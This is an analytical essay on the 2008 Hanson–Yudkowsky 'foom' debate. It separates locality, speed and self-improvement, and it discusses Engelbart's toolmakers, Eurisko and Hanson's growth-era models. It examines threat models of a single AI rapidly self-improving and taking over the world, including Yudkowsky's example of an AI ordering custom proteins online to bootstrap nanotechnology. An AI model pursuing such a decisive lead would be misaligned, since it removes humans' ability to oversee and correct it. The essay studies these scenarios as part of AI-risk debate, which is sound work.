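# Locality, speed and self-improvement in the Hanson–Yudkowsky "foom" debate

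## The 2008 exchange and the three claims inside "foom"

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts how machines as capable as people might arrive and what would happen next. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a single AI very quickly becoming far more capable than everything else in the world. The word combines three claims, each of which can be true while the others are false: that one project pulls far ahead of everyone else (locality), that its rise takes weeks or hours (speed), and that the system's work on improving itself drives the rise (feedback).

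### People and dates

The main record of the exchange is Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), an ebook from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, where Yudkowsky was a research fellow. Hanson was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher, but in this debate he relied mostly on what economists know about growth. Yudkowsky worked on what he called Friendly AI, AI whose final goals are good for people. The two were the main contributors to Overcoming Bias, which, according to Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias*, was a group blog until the site LessWrong was founded in 2009.

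The debate began in June 2008. Hanson wrote about sudden jumps in historical growth rates, and on 23 June Yudkowsky posted *Optimization and the Singularity*, which he described as a down payment on his views. The main exchange began on 12 November, when Hanson described an imaginary company whose tools improve one another, and continued through December, with guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. The ebook followed in 2013, with a transcript of the live debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a long technical report by Yudkowsky. LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* also lists a 2014 post by Hanson titled "I Still Don't Get Foom" and a 2017 exchange about the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero.

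Quotations from the ebook are worth checking against the original posts. Its foreword mentions minor updates and corrections, and some of these change key terms in the debate. Yudkowsky's June essay is titled "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion" in the ebook, and his original phrase "the latest Singularity debate" has become "the latest Intelligence Explosion debate". This matters because the two terms have different meanings. Hanson used "singularity" for any of the rare moments when growth shifted to a faster pace, such as the arrival of farming or of industry. "Intelligence explosion" is the mathematician I. J. Good's phrase for a particular mechanism, in which machines design better machines. Yudkowsky complained in November 2008 that to stretch "singularity" over brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

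The ebook wrongly dates Hanson's post "AI Go Foom" to 10 November 2008, two days before the main exchange began. The post opens by quoting a passage that Hanson published on 18 November, and a later rerun of the series on LessWrong dates the post to 19 November.

### What was at stake

Hanson set out the common ground on 18 November in "Setting the Stage". As he saw it, both men thought machine intelligence was more likely than not within a century and expected it to have almost unprecedented impact and risk. Both thought some people should already be working out how to make it friendly. They also agreed on two ways it might be built. Programmers might write an AI by hand, from a few big insights and many small ones, or engineers might make an emulation, a working software copy of a particular human brain. Hanson expected emulations to come first and Yudkowsky expected hand-written AI, a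 difference Hanson called modest.

Hanson thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would change "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

Those figures apply to several claims taken together, so Hanson's "below 1 percent" does not show which claim he doubted. Someone could give the same answer while expecting AI to transform the world economy within months, with thousands of firms sharing in the growth, or while expecting AI to progress slowly for two hundred years.

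The practical stakes depended mostly on locality. If one system can come to dominate all others, its goals matter more than almost anything else about the future. Hanson granted this, writing that people who feared such an outcome would have to worry about that one competitor's "friendliness". He then listed factors that affect how far the best competitor in a race gets ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky objected to the title of Hanson's post, "Friendliness Factors", arguing that an AI with an enormous lead might still be benevolent and that the post was really about "Local vs. Global Takeoff". He accepted Hanson's factors and added several of his own, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work.

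### Yudkowsky's definition

Yudkowsky stated his claim most precisely in "Recursive Self-Improvement", a post published on 1 December 2008. He expected a "fast, local increase in capability" at some point in the development of AI. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, rather than years or decades. By "FOOM" he meant an AI "way the hell smarter than anything else around", rather than a "little Einstein" with no robot hands. Such an AI could quickly produce technology that humans would need decades to develop. His example was full-scale molecular nanotechnology, or machinery built at the scale of molecules. He suggested that the AI might achieve this by ordering custom proteins over the Internet with a seventy-two-hour turnaround.

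This definition includes speed, locality and a very high level of ability, but not self-improvement. Yudkowsky added self-improvement afterwards to explain why he thought such a rise was likely. A system that surpassed the rest of the world in a week because its designers had found one superb algorithm would satisfy the definition even if it had never modified its own code.

He added that most critics of the scenario objected to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local". So by December at the latest, Yudkowsky recognised that Hanson's objection differed from the usual one, that machines will improve too slowly to cause alarm. Yet the post deals almost entirely with speed and feedback, and he left locality for the following days. He also did not insist on a timescale of weeks or hours. In his closing statement, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he allowed that his core argument would still hold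 if the rise took two years.

Later definitions blurred these distinctions. In July 2011 a reader of LessWrong Wiki asked what the letters of FOOM stood for, and complained that everyone used the word as though its meaning were obvious. An editor replied that it wasn't an acronym but shorthand for a "hard takeoff intelligence explosion". A hard takeoff ordinarily means a rise too fast for people to react to, and a soft takeoff means one slow enough that they can. But LessWrong Wiki's *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a hard takeoff as a fast, abrupt and local increase, and gives self-improvement as the reason to expect it. A reader who learns the term from that definition can't easily accept that the increase would be fast while doubting that it would be local.

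### Hanson's paraphrase

Hanson asked Yudkowsky to lay out the reasoning that led him to expect a single, suddenly superpowerful AI. When he got no answer, he wrote his own version of the argument in "AI Go Foom" and asked whether it was close enough to deserve a reply.

1. A machine intelligence can rewrite all of its source code and redesign its hardware. People understand their own brains too poorly for that, and change themselves mainly by thinking new thoughts. Machines therefore have an advantage in improving themselves.
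2. A mind that concentrates on improving itself, and has no arbitrary limit on its capacity, can probably continue indefinitely. It grows slowly while it is dumb and faster as it gets smarter. Its growth also depends on how many of its parts it can usefully change, so, other things equal, it must grow faster than a human brain.
3. Whatever its initial disadvantage, a system with a faster growth rate eventually wins. If its advantage in growth is large enough, a single computer could go within a few days from below human intelligence to smart enough to take over the world.

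Step 2 introduces feedback, the idea that a smarter system improves faster. The "few days" timescale appears only at the end and depends on the words "large enough". The earlier steps don't establish how large the advantage is, and they would be equally valid if the climb took fifty years.

Locality has the weakest support of the three claims. Steps 1 and 2 compare a machine with a human brain, but step 3 concludes that one machine will beat the rest of the world. That follows only if no one else has a machine that can grow as fast. If a hundred other laboratories own similar systems, every premise about machines and brains can be true without any single machine winning.

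Yudkowsky did not adopt the summary, and described a different kind of argument in a hurried comment below the post. It starts from the whole history of "optimization", his term for the search for improbably good designs, which evolution carried out first and human minds later. He wrote that one fits curves to that history and then asks what they imply for an AI that puts much of its output back into its own ability to search. He expected a flat line if the AI was below a certain threshold and a foom if it was above. So in his view feedback did not guarantee speed, since a weak system might improve itself a little and stop. Hanson replied that everything seemed to depend on which innovations raise the rate of growth and which merely add to the total, a distinction growth economists already paid close attention to.

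### Locality, speed and feedback as separate claims

Locality is the claim that one project or system gains a decisive lead while the rest of the world stays far behind. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a useful illustration from Hanson's later book *The Age of Em*, in which a single AI and a small supporting team begin with resources that are tiny on a global scale and then find a big innovation in their software architecture. The evidence that bears on locality alone is the gap between the leader and everyone else. One would compare the best system's abilities with those of the second best and of all the others combined, and see how long rivals take to catch up. A large and lasting gap would support the claim even if the leader had needed thirty years to open it.

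Speed is the claim about how quickly capability rises, and it must specify whose capability. For a single system, speed is measured by the time it takes to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. For an economy, it is measured by the time total output takes to double. These two speeds can differ. If an AI with one hundred-millionth of the world's productive capacity doubles its own capacity every week, then after ten weeks it has grown about a thousandfold but still accounts for only a hundred-thousandth of the world's total. If instead the whole economy doubles every month and a thousand firms share equally in the growth, the upheaval is unprecedented, but no firm gains on any other.

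Hanson took the second kind of speed very seriously. From the record of past transitions, he had projected that the next one might bring a world economy that doubles every week to every month. By comparison, an economy growing at 3.5 percent a year doubles in about twenty years.

Feedback is the claim that gains in a system's ability make its further gains come faster. Fast progress alone does not show this, because more money, chips or human researchers would also speed up progress. A test of the claim would hold those inputs fixed and check whether a more capable version of a system finds further improvements sooner than a less capable one.

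Recursive self-improvement is the strong form of feedback, in which an AI rewrites the algorithms it thinks with. Yudkowsky insisted on this narrow sense. He argued that inventing agriculture and using the surplus food to support more inventors differs from rewriting one's own source code, and that people had to admit this difference before arguing about whether the results would be alike. More recent writers often use the term more loosely. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it even where humans still do almost all of the work. Another post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, contrasts a "hard" kind, in which an AI modifies itself, with an "easy" kind, in which it creates a successor, and treats the difference as a continuum. Evidence of recursive self-improvement in the broad sense may therefore not test Yudkowsky's version of the claim.

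### Exponential growth and faster

Yudkowsky explained feedback with a bond. If it pays $10 a year and the owner spends the money, the total received grows linearly, to $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. If the owner buys more bonds with each payment, the payments themselves grow. At 10 percent interest, $100 becomes $110, then $121, then $133.10. This growth is exponential because the sum always takes the same time to double, a little over seven years.

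In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. If a system takes twelve months to double its capability, then six months to double it again, then three, then one and a half, it is sixteen times as capable after twenty-two and a half months. A system that doubles every twelve months would be less than four times as capable by then. If the doubling time kept halving forever, the first system would double infinitely many times within two years. Some real constraint, such as the limits of its hardware, has to prevent this.

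Accelerating growth is easy to confuse with fast growth. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, explains fast takeoff mathematically as growth whose rate itself increases over time. Yet a system that doubles every day improves a thousandfold in ten days, even though its percentage growth rate stays constant. A system whose doubling time shrinks from a hundred years to ninety and then to eighty-one grows faster than exponentially, but too slowly to cause alarm. Hanson's paraphrase is ambiguous in a related way. Economists normally use "growth rate" to mean a percentage, and if that percentage rises as a mind gets smarter, growth is faster than exponential. Yudkowsky's reply used a wheelbarrow whose speed is proportional to the distance it has already covered, which gives only an exponential curve, though he warned elsewhere that not every accelerating process is a smooth exponential.

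Doubling times also link speed to locality, but only through the delay before rivals catch up. If capability doubles every year, a project with a six-month head start over a competitor on the same path is about 1.4 times as capable. If it doubles every week, the head start is worth twenty-six doublings, or a factor of about 67 million. But at that rate, a competitor who can copy each advance within a week is never more than a factor of two behind.

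## Engelbart's toolmakers: feedback without a lead

Hanson opened the main exchange with a scenario that takes feedback as given, and asked whether a lead would follow. In "Fund UberTool?" he asked readers to imagine a venture capitalist reviewing an odd business plan. A company called UberTool Corp has found a set of tools that are unusually useful for improving one another, and it plans to spend millions on those improvements. It may sell some minor patents, but it will keep the main improvements for its own toolmakers. It will reveal itself only when its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries.

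The plan relies on an ordinary mechanism. In Hanson's terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when they improve the second. Aid can run in a circle, from A to B to C and back to A. If the circle is short and every link is strong, the whole set may improve very quickly, which Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. He thought such storms usually die out soon, and that no more than three in human history had been large and lasting enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate. He accepted from the start that tools can improve tools, but asked what would persuade an investor that this firm had even a tiny chance of taking over the world.

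Yudkowsky replied that the firm would need a breakthrough on the scale of the first animal brains or the first human brains. He thought Hanson set the standard too low by including farming in his list of such breakthroughs. He also said he would distrust an UberTool Corp that talked about discounted cash flows, since people who really believed in such a tool would not behave like that.

### What the team built and what became of it

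The next day Hanson offered a real example, Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who ran a laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute in the 1960s. His 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, proposed using computers to make people better at solving hard problems. Its research plan has a section headed "Basic Regenerative Feature", which proposed that the researchers use the tools they were developing. Engelbart later recalled that he wanted to feed the laboratory's output back into it to make it more efficient, and that this was the first thing he called "bootstrapping".

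The team produced a working system for publishing hypertext, or text with links that a reader can follow. In 1968 it gave a demonstration in San Francisco to about a thousand computer professionals, who saw a mouse, on-screen editing, video conferencing and email. Charles Irby, who spent seven years on the team, also credited it with multiple windows and integrated text and graphics when he introduced Engelbart's talk in *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop*. The computer scientist Andries van Dam was in the audience for the demonstration. *Historic Firsts*, a page on Engelbart's website, quotes him forty years later, still amazed that the team "had built tools to build tools". These tributes from a colleague and an admirer are good evidence that the loop existed, but not of how much faster it made the work.

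Hanson acknowledged that Engelbart never suggested his team might take over the world, but he thought the conditions for an UberTool were close to ideal. Engelbart had understood, years before almost anyone else, that computers were especially good for making better computer tools, and he knew in detail what those tools would look like. He then led a skilled team on that plan for years. Yet Hanson wrote in "Friendly Teams" that the team "didn't come remotely close to displacing much of anything". It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Some of its researchers went to Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and the company Tymshare took over what remained of the laboratory.

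Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern tools would have made much difference to Engelbart, and he did not think Engelbart had missed some crucial idea. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of people who build and use the tools. He had written earlier, in *Intro to Innovation*, that most of the value of innovation in large systems comes from many small innovations, and that even a big one needs many matching small ones before it is viable. He also wrote there that a system that is better at promoting innovation can still lose to one with a larger source of it, which fits the case of Engelbart's laboratory well.

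If UberTool Corp works in secret, it therefore cuts itself off from most of the people who would find the small improvements. But if it shares its tools to get their help, its rivals get the tools too.

### What widens or narrows the gap

Hanson generalised from this case in "Friendliness Factors". He imagined several firms competing to make the next generation of a product, such as a lawnmower or a mobile phone, and asked how much better the best one would be than the others. He listed fifteen factors that affect the answer.

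Several factors create or widen a gap between firms. Firms with unequal resources make products of unequal quality, and if winning one round helps a firm win the next, their resources become more unequal still. If a resource costs much less to seize and defend than it is worth, the first firm to grab it gains a further advantage. Results also vary more when firms work for a long time, or spend a lot, before anyone compares their products. Lumpiness has a similar effect, because a product whose quality depends on a few crucial choices can be far better or worse than its rivals, whereas the effects of many small choices tend to average out.

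With more competitors, the best is further ahead of the average but closer to the second best. Someone worried about a single dominant AI should therefore specify which gap is dangerous.

Other factors spread the leader's gains around. When firms buy inputs from one another, a winner's success also benefits its suppliers. Firms copy the best of what they can see their rivals doing, and shared standards make it easier to understand and use. Legal barriers can block this sharing, while antitrust policy can stop a few firms from winning too much. If firms own large stakes in one another or share values, they may mind less when another firm wins. Hanson noted that such firms tolerate a wider gap but also share more information, which can narrow it.

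The remaining factors concern customers. If each firm can adapt to a different niche, all of them may survive. The outcome also depends on how strongly sales respond to differences in quality, and on whether people prefer the product everyone else uses, regardless of its quality.

By these criteria Engelbart had little chance of a lasting lead. His tools depended on many small choices, he bought his inputs from the rest of the computer industry, and his team showed its best ideas to a thousand of the people most able to copy them. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022), Hanson was still sceptical of scenarios that rely on very lumpy innovation in any particular future technology. He made an exception for meta-innovations, the rare changes that raise the rate of innovation itself, which he thinks have been very lumpy.

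Yudkowsky asked what set Engelbart apart from the two earlier occasions when, in his view, a takeover of the world had succeeded. He was explicitly leaving out farming and industry. Hanson referred him to *Outside View of Singularity*, a post from June 2008, which gives three possible reasons why the first to adopt a new way of growing have gained less each time:

- Fewer generations now pass in the time the economy takes to double, so a head start lasts for fewer generations.
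- People have become better at sharing information, so a new insight can spread without its holders displacing everyone else.
- Groups that depend on one another can't displace each other as easily as independent ones can.

Hanson admitted that the argument from generations was sensitive to changes in the length of a generation. That is a large concession for software, since a program might produce its successor in days. He considered the other two trends robust. A commenter under the post questioned the information trend, pointing out that farming and industrial methods are hard to keep secret, whereas the owner of an AI can keep its code on a private server. Engelbart's example can't settle that objection, because he wasn't trying to keep his methods secret.

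### The factors Yudkowsky added

Hanson apologised for the wording that had prompted Yudkowsky's complaint and changed it. One factor Yudkowsky then added was the variety of designs in the race, since competitors built on different principles will differ more in performance and may find it harder to use each other's work. Another was whether the competitors share values and expect smooth rewards. Rival AI projects with different values, each hoping to be first to the "Holy Grail", have much less reason to share their work than scientists who want roughly the same things and will pass around an invention like the computer mouse.

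Yudkowsky also mentioned factors that he said other people tended to emphasise, such as binding agreements to share the proceeds and outside powers that limit how much anyone can win. Hanson edited many of these suggestions into his post, so parts of the list reprinted in the ebook are probably joint work. Its entries on antitrust and sharing deals closely resemble Yudkowsky's suggestions.

For Yudkowsky, the most important addition was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its work. He thought recursivity and the way advantages accumulate explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the idea, and that he saw no reason why an AI's advantages should accumulate more than those of a team of people with good tools.

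### A loop that fades

Yudkowsky explained recursivity with an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. A compiler that processes its own code will run faster, but it will normally produce the same output as before, so a second pass gains nothing. Yudkowsky found an exception in a compiler that usually runs out of time before it has tried every available improvement, so that a faster version finds a few more. If the first pass makes it 20 percent faster, the extra speed might add another 4 percentage points, then 0.8, and so on. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so the total never exceeds 25 percent.

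He called this ratio *k*, a term borrowed from the physics of nuclear chain reactions, in which each splitting atom may set off one or more others. For the compiler, *k* is 0.2. When *k* is below 1, the improvements die away.

Yudkowsky argued in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", published on 26 November, that Engelbart's loop faded in the same way. Engelbart correctly saw that writing would be much easier with a computer that could cut and paste text than with a typewriter. But most of the work of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments, which the brain does through processes its owner can't observe. If Engelbart had overestimated the typewriter's share of the work by a factor of ten, an expected improvement of 20 percent would really be 2 percent. The same would apply to inventing better computers, where the hard part happens "in the shower". Yudkowsky also thought that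 Engelbart had pictured users as clever as himself, and that no software could make them so.

This diagnosis is partly guesswork. Yudkowsky said that he was reading heavily between the lines of a single paper, and the factor of ten was only a supposition. Hanson had already challenged an earlier figure of Yudkowsky's, asking whether an office worker with modern computer tools was only 10 percent more productive than one in the 1950s, "even at the task of creating better computer tools". Yudkowsky answered that he had meant improvement that people could reinvest in making still better tools, and that office work was the wrong place to look for it. He pointed out that some programmers still swore by Emacs, an old text editor, and doubted that computer science would be far behind where it is now if no one had invented the mouse. His reply answers the question about offices but gives no figure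 for toolmaking, which was the harder half of what Hanson had asked.

The next obstacle the post describes is the size of the outside world. Suppose the outside world has a thousand times as many brains as the firm, and the firm's tools make its staff 50 percent more productive, then another 10 percent, then another 1 percent. Multiplied together, those gains make each person about 1.67 times as productive, which is far too little to offset a thousandfold disadvantage. The firm also gets most of its progress from other people. If it creates only 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by half a percent.

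Yudkowsky added the next day, in "Total Nano Domination", that a software group has to buy its chips from Intel and its electricity from a power company, and can't improve either product while someone else makes it. Even so, he didn't believe Engelbart would have succeeded by making his own chips and generating his own power, because he thought the advantage from using computers to make computers was still too weak.

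### Two explanations of one failure

Hanson mostly granted the feedback loop but denied that it yields a lead, while Yudkowsky mostly denied that the loop was strong, but each used both arguments. Hanson argued that the feedback was weak when he wrote in "Friendly Teams" that the team's tools did not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving its tools. Yudkowsky's thousand outside brains and outside suppliers are reasons why a small group would fail to pull ahead even with a fairly good loop.

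Both explanations are consistent with the failure of Engelbart's team to pull ahead. A weak loop would have left the team roughly where it started, while a strong loop whose products spread quickly would have advanced the whole industry along with it. To tell which happened, one would need to know whether each generation of tools let the team build the next one faster with the same staff and budget. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky offered such a measurement. Engelbart's own early estimate comes from a fictional user of the future system in his 1962 report, who guesses that three people working with it would be perhaps ten times as effective as three people without it.

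The team's collapse is poor evidence too. Military and space agencies were cutting their research budgets then, and some of Engelbart's staff had lost faith in his vision of large shared computers and preferred personal ones. A laboratory with an excellent feedback loop could have lost its funding and staff for the same reasons. Engelbart also demonstrated his tools in public, so his career did not test UberTool's central idea of improving in secret until no one could compete.

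The later history of computing as a whole provides better evidence. Yudkowsky observed that people routinely use compilers to write other programming tools, and theorem-proving software to help design chips. Yet no person, group or country turned a lead in computing into control of the world. He allowed that Engelbart had succeeded in one sense, since "computer mice did take over the world", but they spread broadly and slowly, as part of ordinary economic growth. Hanson could take this very large case of feedback without locality as support for his view that improvements leak, though Yudkowsky could reply that he did not consider computers "very deeply recursive" so far.

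### From toolmakers to an AI that rewrites itself

Hanson ended "Friendly Teams" by asking why a small team of AI minds, or a single one, should be any more likely than UberTool to improve itself rapidly and take over. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools left the toolmakers' minds as they were. Engelbart would have agreed. *Improving Our Ability to Improve* compares computers to shovels and bulldozers, which help people dig but don't dig by themselves. If each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, Yudkowsky wrote, "we would have had a situation on our hands". An AI that rewrites the algorithms it thinks with would be more like that imaginary mouse than the real one, so the weak feedback in Engelbart's laboratory is little reason to expect weak feedback in such an AI.

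Yudkowsky's example of a self-improving program was Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It worked by rules of thumb and could revise them, including the rules it used for revising rules. It became champion of a space-fleet war game without having played a human before. Yudkowsky thought its self-improvement loop was more closed than any before it, but the improvements ran out, even though Lenat helped prune the rules. Yudkowsky attributed this to a lack of the abstract insight that lets people search for ideas efficiently. So to keep improving itself, a program needs to be good at finding changes worth making, as well as having access to its own workings.

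Hanson doubted that changes to a mind deserved a category of their own. He said that many important innovations had let people usefully change something they could not before, and that each had increased the possibilities for improving everything else. He asked why Yudkowsky called only changes to mental architecture "recursive". Yudkowsky's reason was that a brain's algorithms lie beneath all its knowledge and skills, so changing them affects everything above. That is plausible, but it concerns how strongly improvements feed back into further improvement. Hanson's point about the thousands of small insights would still apply, because a very clever AI might still need them and would have to find them itself or get them from others.

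Yudkowsky accepted that this was a strong argument, but wrote that it would be "a different story" if UberTool were itself a mind and could automate more and more of the intellectual work that outsiders do. The share of the work done inside the project then matters at least as much as the strength of the feedback loop. If progress made inside and outside a project simply adds up, a project that creates 1 percent of the progress it uses speeds up its overall progress by 9 percent when it becomes ten times as productive. An AI that creates 90 percent of the progress it uses would advance about nine times as fast after the same gain. It would still have to keep its improvements from its rivals for long enough to turn that speed into a lead.

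## Farming, industry and brain emulations: fast growth shared by many

Hanson doubted that one project could hide its improvements from rivals for long, but he believed that growth could become extremely fast. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) told readers of a mailing list that the world economy, which was doubling every fifteen years, might within about fifty years be doubling in somewhere between one month and four years. By June 2008 he expected a doubling time of a week to a month. He expected the whole economy to grow this fast, with many firms and countries sharing in the growth. He thought the most likely cause was emulating human brains in software.

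### Growth as a sequence of eras

The forecast comes from a model that Hanson fitted to two million years of world output in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, he was the first to study output rather than population over such a long period. The series has 54 data points, and the older ones are based on population estimates, because for most of history people lived near subsistence and total output grew roughly in step with population.

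Hanson supposed that economic history consists of a few eras, each with a constant doubling time. He modeled the change from one era to the next with a standard formula in economics, (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*), where *x* is what the old way of growing contributes to output and *y* is what the new way contributes. When *a* is 1, the two contributions add up. When *a* is large, the total follows whichever contribution is bigger, so the switch is abrupt. When *a* is close to zero, the economy changes over slowly.

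The best fit gave *a* = 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Hanson found this reasonable because farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labour, so farming pushed foraging aside. Better farming, however, freed workers for industry, which in turn supplied better farm technology.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era | Doublings during the era |
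|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | not known | about 16 |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times | more than 9.2 |

The top row, unlike the others, tracks the size of the largest animal brains. Hanson included it because an economy of human-like creatures could not begin until large brains had evolved.

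Hanson extrapolated by assuming that the next speed-up would resemble one of the last three. The industrial doubling time is 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. If the next jump is as large as the one that came with farming, which shortened the doubling time by a factor of 250, the new doubling time is 1.3 weeks. A jump as large as the one that came with industry gives 2.3 weeks, and one as large as the one that came with foraging gives a little over two weeks.

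The economy has also doubled a fairly similar number of times in each era. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson used this to explain why the great transitions come closer and closer together, since an era with a shorter doubling time completes its doublings sooner. Foragers took about two million years to complete nine doublings, which would take about five months at 2.3 weeks each. An era of very fast growth might therefore be brief, and Hanson allowed that a still faster era, or the physical limits to growth, could follow within a few years.

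In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, June 2008), Hanson wrote that if the transition came on as gradually as the Industrial Revolution did, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of first departing noticeably from its usual fluctuations. Within another two years, it might grow a million-fold.

### How far the numbers can bear this

Three ratios are very little evidence for a forecast of this size. One compares an economy with the size of animal brains. Two depend on how fast the foraging population grew, and Hanson had only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC.

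The figure of 6.3 years for industry is also an inference, since the actual economy was doubling about every fifteen years. Hanson attributed the difference to a long, slow changeover that was still under way, in which the industrial contribution would overtake the older one only in about 2020. Under his formula, the growth rate at that point is the average of the two eras' rates, or a doubling every twelve or thirteen years. World output has actually grown by about 3 percent a year, so it takes more than twenty years to double. So 6.3 years was probably too short, and every forecast that starts from it is too fast by the same proportion.

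The popular version of the argument, in IEEE Spectrum, has a related problem. Hanson started from a doubling time of fifteen years and a speed-up of 60 to 250 times. That gives a new doubling time of three weeks to three months, but he wrote that it would be a week to a month. His range fits the 6.3-year doubling time from the earlier paper.

A different choice of curve changes the forecast much more. Hanson also tried adding up four exponentials, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. He found the 58-year era hard to interpret and preferred the three-era version, but the two fit the past almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percent. With four exponentials, the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years. The longest of these doubling times is more than a hundred times the shortest one forecast by his preferred model.

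Hanson checked both versions by fitting them only to data from before 1900 and using them to predict how much the economy would grow in the twentieth century. The sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth and his preferred model predicted 22-fold, while the economy grew 37-fold. He concluded that the model was worse at dating a transition than at estimating the growth rate that would follow it. In the abstract of a later version, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a much faster era within a century.

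Growth may have accelerated continuously rather than in separate eras, as more people had more ideas, which raised output and so supported more people. *A note on historical economic growth* leans towards this view and finds no strong reason why separate eras should follow a regular pattern, though it accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess if they do. A contributor to the discussion at *Does economic history point toward a singularity* thought the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might add little to verbal argument.

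In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if his series of exponentials didn't continue. Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half. That left at least an even chance that the world economy's growth would one day speed up by roughly the same factor as it had in the move from farming to industry. Hanson doubted other parts of Yudkowsky's scenario, but he did not think change on that scale was absurd.

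### The protected level

Yudkowsky thought Hanson had drawn the wrong graph. In his June 2008 essay, he separated whatever does the designing, which he called the meta level, from whatever gets designed, which he called the object level. Natural selection designed the cat, and a cat's anatomy is far more complicated than the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection that produced it, but cats do not alter that cycle. People likewise invent sciences and technologies with brains that have the same parts as those of the first farmers. Whoever discovered Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, could not rewrite his own brain to follow it.

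In both cases the level that does the optimising, which Yudkowsky called the protected level, stays fixed while its products accumulate. Progress can still accelerate, because one discovery opens the way to others. He compared the process to a search that jumps from island to island, where good islands tend to lie next to better ones, "but the jumper doesn't change its legs".

Very occasionally, a product changes the process that made it. Yudkowsky's main example was sex, which added the mixing of genes to natural selection. He also counted cells, DNA, writing and science, though he thought writing and science had changed how the brain works only slightly. He wrote that after such an event, a new epoch begins and everything goes faster.

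An AI that could redesign itself down to its machine code would have no protected level of this kind. The machine code would stay fixed at first, and the laws of physics later, but neither does any designing. Yudkowsky expected a weak system of this sort to achieve nothing, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. He thought past growth would no longer be a guide if the system was strong enough to improve its own ability to improve, because all of that growth happened while the designers stayed the same. He proposed plotting the optimisation put into a process against the designs it produces, and then asking what happens when the output becomes the input.

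The next doubling time should therefore depend on what the next big innovation is. Yudkowsky imagined a series of drugs that each added five points to people's IQ, and found it plausible that the economy would then double about every seven years. He thought a one-month doubling time was too fast for the drugs and too slow for an AI that could improve itself, had molecular factories and thought millions of times faster than people.

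This is a good objection to treating a doubling time as a law of nature, but we can't infer from it how many AIs there will be. Yudkowsky added that his AI would not be bound to cooperate with large societies of its equals either, but called that "a separate topic".

### "Transition inequality"

In "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism", posted the same day, Hanson observed that Yudkowsky had "said nothing about what his theory implies for transition inequality", meaning how unevenly the gains fall when the economy moves to a faster way of growing. He had already argued in *Outside View of Singularity* that these gains had become less concentrated with each transition. Britain began the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe, although Western Europe gained a good deal relative to everyone else. Hanson expected "only a moderate amount of inequality"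 in the next transition.

So Hanson had separated the speed of growth from its locality five months before the main exchange. If Yudkowsky was right about protected levels, and the next innovation would change the designers themselves, growth might be much faster than Hanson's model implied. Whether one system or ten thousand gained from it would still depend on how quickly the innovation spread.

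Hanson did not think the two growth forecasts conflicted yet. His own averaged over the possibilities for the next great innovation, and neither man had claimed that this innovation would be an AI able to rewrite itself. But he objected that Yudkowsky relied on a new and untested theory, while he himself used ideas about innovation that social scientists had examined for decades.

He then tried to test the theory. As he read it, the largest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. He compared this prediction with a list of five dramatic events in the fossil record, between 3.8 and 0.6 billion years ago, and found that perhaps two of them involved a change in how evolution itself worked. In human history, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry had raised growth rates by similar factors, although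 on the theory the arrival of humans should have raised them far more than the other two.

The causes did not seem to match either. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and their writing did little to improve farming. Hanson thought farming began when people had finally learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution, so he guessed that industry needed networks of specialists that only a large, dense economy could support. He concluded that the ability of AI systems to change their own design "need not give such systems anything like the wisdom" to change it usefully.

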